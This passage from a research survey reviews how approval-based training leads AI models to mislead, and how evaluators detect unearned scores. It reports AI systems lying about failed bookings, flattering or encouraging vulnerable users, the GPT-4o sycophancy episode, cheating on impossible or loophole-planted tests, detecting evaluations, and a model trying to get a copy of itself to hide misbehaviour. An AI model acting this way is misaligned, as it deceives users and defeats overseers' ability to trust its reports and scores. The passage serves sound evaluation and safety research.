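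Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and its reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but not why its accuracy fell in the original experiment.

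The critics corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers would be. Their critique also casts less doubt on the programming result. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect.

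In that reply, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long articles. Their point about time is fair, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and their judges had three minutes. But a judge can still look up a quotation in three minutes, which the reward model could not do. The only reason they give for hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer is that some companies lack the computing power to do better.

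The 2024 paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing text. The reading results still demonstrate well what RLHF can do to people's judgement when accuracy is not rewarded, but they are poor evidence of how much a carefully run RLHF process misleads people.

### Training on users' approval

Paid raters usually judge answers to questions that other people asked. Developers can also train on free feedback from a system's users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below a chatbot's replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this training might lead to, using other language models to simulate the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations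 that the simulated users had rated as especially good or bad.

One group of users wanted to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Another group described a harmful urge, for example to go back to drugs, and gave good feedback when the assistant encouraged it. The assistant learned to do so within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, changed in the same direction.

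A model is likely to encourage bad decisions if every user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the second experiment with only 2 per cent of users responding in this way. The text describing users to the model implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained model encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful behaviour and gave appropriate advice to nearly everybody else.

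Two per cent is enough because the model can tell the groups apart. If it had to answer everyone in the same way, an answer that pleased 2 per cent of users and put off the rest would be rated poorly overall. Because it can instead raise the 2 per cent's ratings without lowering anyone else's, the highest-rated policy treats them as if they were the only users, although their small number gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

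The problem is also hard to find when only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people regardless of the facts. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original.

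Two attempts to prevent the behaviour gave mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve scores on the public tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better on the whole. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether the weather was suitable. The filter had removed the lies it could detect, but users still disliked hearing about errors.

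No real users took part, and the researchers concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people. Their argument requires only that a small minority respond this way and that the model has some clue to who they are. A model usually has no such clue about a paid rater, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Chandna and colleagues also stress this distinction between users and paid raters in their critique (Micah Carroll worked on both studies). They doubt that the 2024 reading experiment is strong evidence about training on paid raters' judgements, but they accept that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products.

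### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

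The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This would fit the simulations, since a model can use memory to learn what a particular user likes to hear.

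Several checks failed to stop the release. The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new version, but the comparison was unlikely to expose the problem, because a model trained to earn a thumbs-up will get better ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

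Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but would do less for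 users who go on enjoying the flattery.

Neither account reports how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people acted on its advice, so the episode shows that a large developer's checks can miss flattery, but not how much harm resulted.

### Judges who expect the system to be right

People usually have an opinion of a model before they read its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who knew that a system was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

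Trusting such a system is partly reasonable. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was known to get 75 per cent of them right. Someone who believes that figure should side against the model only if the evidence they find is more than three times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. A person who agreed every time would be right 75 per cent of the time, which may well be better than they would do alone. But their judgements would be useless as training feedback, because they would accept every answer, right or wrong, and t − f would be zero. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is 95 per cent accurate will look 95 per cent accurate too.

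Half of the participants had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve their accuracy when the model was wrong. Suppose it made them 9 points more accurate on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and 3 points less accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracy would be unchanged, but f would fall by 9 points and t by only 3, so their feedback would reward correctness more. Reporting only the judges' overall accuracy can hide this improvement.

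In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and then did their own research online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because some participants found misleading pages. Giving judges more than three minutes and access to sources does not guarantee that they will catch more errors.

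Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. Some of the benefit probably came from participants who knew things the model did not. They could answer what they knew and defer to the model on the rest, without being good at spotting its mistakes. This advantage will shrink as models learn more. On the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, although people may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest.

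### Blind spots in reward models

Reward models learn from judgements like these. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw. Just over half of the pairs answered questions about law, policy and compliance. Lawyers prepared the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students then reviewed the pairs. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark of general questions.

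A reward model passes a pair if it scores the sound answer higher, so guessing would pass about 50 per cent of pairs. Liu and colleagues divided the flaws into 13 kinds. The last two columns below give the kind on which each reward model did worst.

| Reward model (parameters) | All pairs (%) | Sycophantic pairs (%) | Worst kind (%) | Flaw in the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 | False or unsupported authority |
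| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 82.8 | 81.9 | 65.7 | False or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 79.9 | 82.9 | 61.4 | Broken reasoning |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.2 | 64.8 | 21.4 | Missing caveats |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 71.8 | 74.3 | 40.0 | Missing caveats |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0 | 78.6 | 43.5 | Polished style hiding errors |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 70.0 | 63.3 | 45.7 | Answer to a different question |
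| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 67.5 | 82.9 | 33.9 | False or unsupported authority |

Five of the eight reward models did worse than guessing on at least one kind of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2 failed to prefer the careful answer in almost four out of five pairs where the rewrite had removed appropriate caveats. A legal assistant trained against it would be rewarded for sounding more certain than it should.

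The reward models failed on between 14 and 37 per cent of the sycophantic pairs, in which the flawed answer agrees too readily with the user or drops such caveats. The GPT-4o episode provided no comparable figure. These percentages measure the reward models' errors and do not show how sycophantic a finished chatbot would be.

The largest model came third overall, behind models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues write that it does worse than those two on most kinds of flaw, but their figures show it doing better than each of them on six kinds and worse on five.

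A reward model's worst kind of error may matter more to a developer than its average error, because training moves a policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. This can cause overoptimisation even if the reward model ranks 84 per cent of response pairs correctly.

The reward models may have learned some of these errors from people. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which people approved of flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model that learns to predict those people's judgements will learn to approve of such answers too. But Liu and colleagues did not have ordinary raters judge the same pairs, so some of the errors may come from the models alone. More comparisons from the same people could correct an error that only the model makes, but would reinforce an error that those people make too.

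These are open models of modest size, and the large developers' own reward models may do better.

### When feedback makes answers more accurate

Training on approval can still reward real quality, because good answers also tend to look good. One speaker in the online dialogue argues that RLHF reinforces a mixture of what looks good and what is good, so whatever the system ends up aiming for will include some real quality. The other agrees that a slightly wrong reward is harmless if it is approximately right everywhere, and sees the danger in regions where people's ratings are wildly wrong.

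The corrected reading experiment supports the first speaker, at least for modest amounts of training. Its reward model had learned from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena's users, not from an answer key. When that model was given the story, training with it raised the policy's accuracy by 23 points. User feedback is also informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its problem came after the balance between that signal and others changed.

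In each of these cases, accuracy improved or held up as long as the reward could distinguish a good answer from a pleasing one. The misleading behaviour appeared when it couldn't, because the reward model had no passage to check, the user couldn't see the booking error, or the user wanted encouragement more than advice.

Wen and colleagues also ran their experiment with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and the resulting model misled judges far less often than the one trained with ordinary RLHF. But the judges' approval rose only slightly, and in some cases it fell. In the reading task, the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well, so its arguments were unconvincing and the judges often marked that they were unsure. A developer who chose between the two models by human approval would have released the one that misled judges more often.

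## Checking whether a high score was earned

There are several ways to check a high score that seems unearned. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, but they catch different problems, and passing one is weak evidence that the score would pass the others.

### A second measure

The simplest check is to score the same work with a measure that was not used in training and that the system could not consult while it worked. If developers trained the driver assistant on users' opinions of its logs, they could restart a sample of the machines and see whether the driver loads.

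In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a second measure can make. They gave 14 models eight attempts each at 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on a set of provided cases, and an isolated program then scored the finished work on hidden cases. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers also scored the finished work on the provided cases, using the same formula. Scores run from 0 for the starting design to 100 for an estimate of what is attainable.

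The models' work scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. One in seven software attempts passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap, at 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if judged on the provided cases. Still, the 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, so scores that are far too high can still be a fair guide to which model is better.

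A gap between the visible and hidden scores does not prove that the agent fitted its work to the visible cases, because the hidden cases may be harder. Cole and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the agents' gap with that of a fixed reference design on the same two sets. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best-known designs, on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

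A system's own estimate of how well it did is not a reliable check. When 14 models read the logs of their own runs and predicted the hidden scores, all of them overestimated them, by 21 points on average. More testing on the same cases didn't help either. Two models that were given an extra hour and told to validate every change resubmitted their old work unchanged more often, but scored no higher.

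The main burden of a second measure is writing the cases and keeping them secret. A developer who repeatedly picks models by their scores on the hidden cases is also optimising for those scores, so the cases eventually need replacing. A second observer can help only if it distinguishes cases that the first one confuses, as Mahran's condition requires. It may also fail to show where an answer came from. The answer that o3 copied from the grader's files in Thaman's benchmark was correct, so it would have passed any further test of correctness.

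### Tasks that no honest run can pass

A developer can detect some of these exploits by setting tasks with no honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks with automated tests and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In one task the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The models were instructed to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could therefore pass only by violating the description.

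ImpossibleBench makes two altered versions of each of 103 short programming puzzles and 349 bug fixes from real software projects. One version changes a single expected value in the tests, so that a correct program fails. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no ordinary program can pass both. On the bug fixes, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with a changed value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On the puzzles with a changed value, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

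These models date from 2025, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The effects of the setup are more useful to someone designing a test today:

| Tasks with contradictory tests | Change to the setup | GPT-5's exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | From looser instructions to the strictest | 92% → 1% |
| Bug fixes | From looser instructions to strict ones | 66% → 54% |
| Bug fixes | Adding an option to stop and call for a person | 54% → 9% |

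The option to stop cut o3's cheating rate from 49 to 12 per cent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful exploits close to zero for the models that attempted them, but it also worsened performance on the original tasks. With differences this large, a percentage for how often GPT-5 cheats means very little without the test conditions.

Impossible tasks are easy to make, because a language model can write the altered tests, but somebody has to check that the tasks are impossible. For the bug fixes, Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution and an empty one against each altered test, and removed the task if either passed. This eliminated 8.8 per cent of the tasks with a changed value and 3.4 per cent of those with contradictory tests. The puzzles had no standard solutions to run, so very low rates on them should be read with some caution.

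The method counts only exploits that work, so a model that tries to defeat the tests and fails gets the same zero as one that reports the contradiction. A pass is also not always a deliberate exploit, since a model might take the altered test as a correction to the description. Claude Opus 4.1 justified one such solution as preserving backward compatibility, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

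A high exploit rate does give a reason to distrust scores on ordinary tasks. If a model honestly solves a share h of the tasks and exploits its way past a share c of the rest, then

score = h + (1 − h) × c

A model that legitimately solves 60 per cent of tasks and exploits half the remainder scores 80 per cent. If c, the share of the remainder it exploits, were only 10 per cent, the same score would mean it had legitimately solved about 78 per cent. The formula can show that a score may be inflated, but it can't reliably correct the score, because nobody knows whether a model exploits difficult tasks as often as impossible ones.

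### Loopholes planted on purpose

Researchers can make the same kind of count on tasks that a model can complete honestly by planting loopholes in them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text games. Each game had a simulated file system, and software recorded an exploit whenever a model used one of four kinds of loophole. In the single-player games, a file contained the solution, or the game's code had a bug, such as one that let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi. In the two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model add text to what the opponent read.

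Twelve models played each game in sequences of three, with five sequences per game. The rates below are the share of sequences with at least one exploit.

| Loophole | Average rate (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | 12.7 | 0 (three models) | 56.3 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game | 34.8 | 8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50 (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5 | 0 (five models) | 60 (GLM-5.1) |
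| Changing what the opponent reads | 3.8 | 0 (seven models) | 31.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Average of all four | 17.2 | 8.5 (GPT-5.4) | 28.5 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the game bugs least often but had by far the highest rate of changing what its opponent read, so a developer who planted only one kind of loophole could easily pick the wrong model. The individual figures are also rough. Only five games had planted bugs, which gives 25 sequences per model, so a single sequence changes the bug rate by 4 percentage points.

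The count needs no human reviewer or judge model. Planting the loopholes takes work, because each bug has to suit its game, although the files transfer easily between games. The method also relies on the original game having no other bugs, because the software cannot count an exploit that nobody planted.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a flag does not establish intent. The rules did not forbid reading other files, so a model might open one out of curiosity, and a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. They argue against accident partly because a model that had used a loophole once, and remembered earlier games, almost always used it again. Repetition does make accident unlikely, but a model that had found the file and assumed it was allowed to read it would naturally do so again too. Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced the rate for every model they tested this way but did not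 bring it to zero, and the remaining exploits are harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

They also found that models exploited the games more as the games got harder, but in ImpossibleBench, models exploited the impossible versions of easy tasks more than those of hard ones. The effort the shortcut takes could explain both results. Reading a solution file takes the same effort however hard the game is, whereas defeating the tests of a large software project may require understanding much of the project first. This pattern would follow from Thaman's explanation that models exploit a task when the shortcut is simpler than honest work.

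### Reading the whole run

Nobody can plant every possible loophole, so someone also has to look at what the system did. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that reviewers who see only finished work miss some exploits. Reviewers can instead read the complete record of a run, including the agent's commands and any changes it later reversed.

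In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues count a run as containing an exploit attempt if the agent acted to raise its score without doing the intended work and its commands show that purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because models reveal very different amounts of reasoning. Attempts count even if they fail or the agent undoes them. For example, the model Inkling edited a tool to conceal changes it had made outside the permitted files, and this counts even though it then reversed the edit.

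The researchers found attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3 per cent. In ten of these, the program returned stored copies of the worked examples, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Excluding those ten lowers the rate to 1.0 per cent. The researchers list another 11 borderline cases separately, and counting each as a run with an attempt would raise the rate to 1.7 per cent. Eight attempts had earned points, and setting those scores to zero did not change any model's rank.

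Exploit attempts were too rare to explain most of the 18-point gap between provided and hidden cases. Even if all 38 runs had scored 100 on the provided cases and zero on the hidden ones, they would account for less than 2 of the 18 points. Most of the unearned score came from work that involved no exploit attempt but overfitted the provided cases or failed under new conditions, so an audit for cheating would have missed it.

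The best model in OWE-Bench processed an average of 211 million tokens per attempt, far more than people could review, so language models read every run and people checked the positive findings. This removes false alarms but does not reveal what the reviewers missed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no recorded exploit attempts in 208 runs, but Cole and colleagues rightly say that observing no exploits does not establish their absence. Even if the runs were independent and the reviewers perfect, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent.

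### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs, 2 per cent of which contain an exploit. It catches 90 per cent of the exploits and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the runs without one.

| | Exploit | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, or about 27 per cent. The monitor is fairly accurate, but honest runs are so common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct ones. If 20 per cent of runs contained an exploit, 82 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A person should therefore check each alarm before anyone punishes a model or changes its score, and checking 67 runs is much less work than reading 1,000.

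The number of alarms is also a poor estimate of the exploit rate, since 6.7 per cent is more than three times the true figure. Someone who knows the monitor's error rates can correct it:

exploit rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected estimate of the exploit rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. When exploits are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 6 per cent but the evaluator assumed 5, a true exploit rate of 2 per cent would be estimated at more than 3 per cent.

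A catch rate of 90 per cent is optimistic for complicated work. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on runs that had passed impossible tasks, so every run contained an exploit. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits on the short puzzles. On the bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, the monitor in the table would miss 10 exploits, and only 10 of its 59 alarms would be right.

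Missed exploits are harder to find than false alarms. Someone who reads 50 of the 933 runs without an alarm has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two missed exploits. Impossible tasks and planted loopholes help because they supply runs that the evaluator already knows contain an exploit.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

An evaluator who detects an exploit must still decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and exploits three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if exploits count as failures, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70 per cent if they count as successes.

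METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

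| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

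The choice of scoring rule changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks. METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. When the scoring rule changes a result this much, publishing all three figures is more honest than choosing one.

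### What a report has to state

These examples suggest what a reader needs to know before trusting an exploit rate or a score.

A report should state the unit of analysis. Roth and colleagues' average of 17.2 per cent is a rate per sequence of three games. The rate per game would be 5.7 per cent if the model exploited one game in each flagged sequence, and 17.2 per cent if it exploited all three. Someone comparing the average with a rate per task could be wrong by a factor of three.

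A report of a high score should describe the system's access to the tests, including whether it could read them, edit them or submit repeatedly. Allowing several submissions in ImpossibleBench raised the average exploit rate on one set of tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. The report should also include the instructions, even those that seem to matter only for efficiency. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft design instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the runs finished within four hours anyway.

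The number of runs limits how much an evaluator can conclude from finding no exploits. An evaluator needs 299 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it occurs in 1 per cent of runs. Evaluators should also state whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6 in OWE-Bench but reached 68.3 when the researchers counted only its best attempt at each task.

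Finally, readers need to know the **rule for judging an exploit**, including whether failed attempts count, what evidence is enough, who applied the rule and how exploits affected the scores. For the driver assistant, a good summary might read: "The driver loaded after a restart in 340 of 400 runs, each on a different machine. The assistant could read the test program but not edit it. Reviewers read every command and counted any attempt to alter the log, successful or not. They found six attempts, and we scored those runs as failures."

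In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their own survey of 373 studies, they avoided comparing figures when differences in procedure meant that the studies measured different things. They also recorded the version of each benchmark where the study gave it. Stating the version is useful because developers revise benchmarks and their graders.

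Readers should also know who could change the report. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these checks assume that a system behaves roughly the same in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform or look for weaknesses in the scoring.

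Suppose a model exploits 10 per cent of tasks that it takes for real work, and none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure an exploit rate of 2 per cent. Running more of the same tests will make that figure more precise but won't bring it closer to 10 per cent.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this problem, which resembles Baum and colleagues' point about training. If a cue that suggests a test is present throughout an evaluation, no one can tell from the results whether a policy always follows the rules or follows them only when the cue is there. A policy that has overfitted to the format of tests would produce the same results, so the problem does not require a scheming model. As a small example, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when the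 prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

The proof limits what a good test result can establish, but tests can still reveal bad behaviour. How much the proof matters in practice depends on how well models detect tests and how they behave when they do.

#### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three large developers did better than that developer's older ones.

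This measures ability under direct questioning. It does not show how often a model wonders unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether the thought affects its behaviour. The model that wrote a real-use transcript also accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and the models generally rated Claude's transcripts the most natural. Li and colleagues corrected for this because researchers could otherwise mistake a difference in writing style for evaluation awareness.

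Developers also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an analysis of that model's internal activity. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the analysis found signs that the model considered it might be in a test.

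#### What recognition does to behaviour

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and, judging by its internal activity, appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who similarly found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who showed that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

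Frequent recognition of a test therefore doesn't prove the test invalid, but evaluators have sometimes found it serious enough to withhold results. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether another leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. METR also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment.

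*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. At a minimum, an evaluator should say whether a figure refers to what the model says when asked, what it says unprompted, its internal activity, or a change in its behaviour, which is the only one of the four that directly biases the score.

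Evaluators can look for such a change by running the same tasks with and without obvious cues that the model is being tested. Those with access to a model's internals can also alter its internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators seldom have that access, so they also need records of ordinary use, like those Ofria kept of his digital organisms.

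### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. The reasoning can reveal a plan that the final answer does not show, as when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that a bug might have an existing fix somewhere on the machine. It can also help distinguish an exploit from a mistake that looks the same in the commands.

Written reasoning is much better evidence when it shows a problem than when it doesn't. A model may leave out what influenced it, and a monitor may accept a plausible excuse, as one did when Claude Opus 4.1 cited backward compatibility. This is another reason to audit the commands as well.

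Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing about an exploit, it can avoid the penalty either by giving the exploit up or by using it without mentioning it. METR looks favourably on OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, because this reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so overt, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot show whether training has made a model behave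 better or hide its misbehaviour better, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

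## Working out whether the system was pursuing the measure

Suppose a check shows that the driver assistant left a clean log but the driver doesn't load. The developer knows that the approval was unearned but doesn't know what to fix, because four causes could have produced the same session.

The assistant may have made a mistake, such as losing an error message while copying text from one file to another. Or the measure may be faulty, so that training rewarded clean logs and the assistant learned to produce them. More practice would help it avoid mistakes but wouldn't fix a faulty measure. The assistant may also have learned the wrong goal from a sound measure. For example, if the newest driver was always the right one in training, it may have learned to install the newest driver, and it needs more varied training. Finally, it may work out what determines its score and aim at that, in which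 case changing the grader would only lead it to aim at whatever the new grader rewards.

### Separating the measure from the outcome

A clean log and a working driver usually go together, so the developer can learn little from ordinary sessions about which of them the assistant's behaviour follows. The developer has to create sessions in which the assistant can achieve one without the other.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that supports it |
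|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Whether losing a message raises or lowers the score | The installation and its difficulty | The assistant loses both kinds of message equally often |
| Faulty measure | Whether the driver works | The log | The score stays the same |
| Wrong goal | Which version of the driver works | A grader that loads the driver | The assistant still installs the newest version, and its score falls |
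| Pursuit of the score | The grader, with the assistant told about it | The installation and what the user wants | The assistant's behaviour follows each new grader |

A careless assistant should lose confirmations of success about as often as it loses errors. If it loses 30 in every 100 errors but only 4 in every 100 confirmations, carelessness is a poor explanation. The test for a faulty measure depends only on how the grader scores two sessions with the same log, not on the assistant. Finding that the measure is faulty therefore doesn't rule out any of the other causes.

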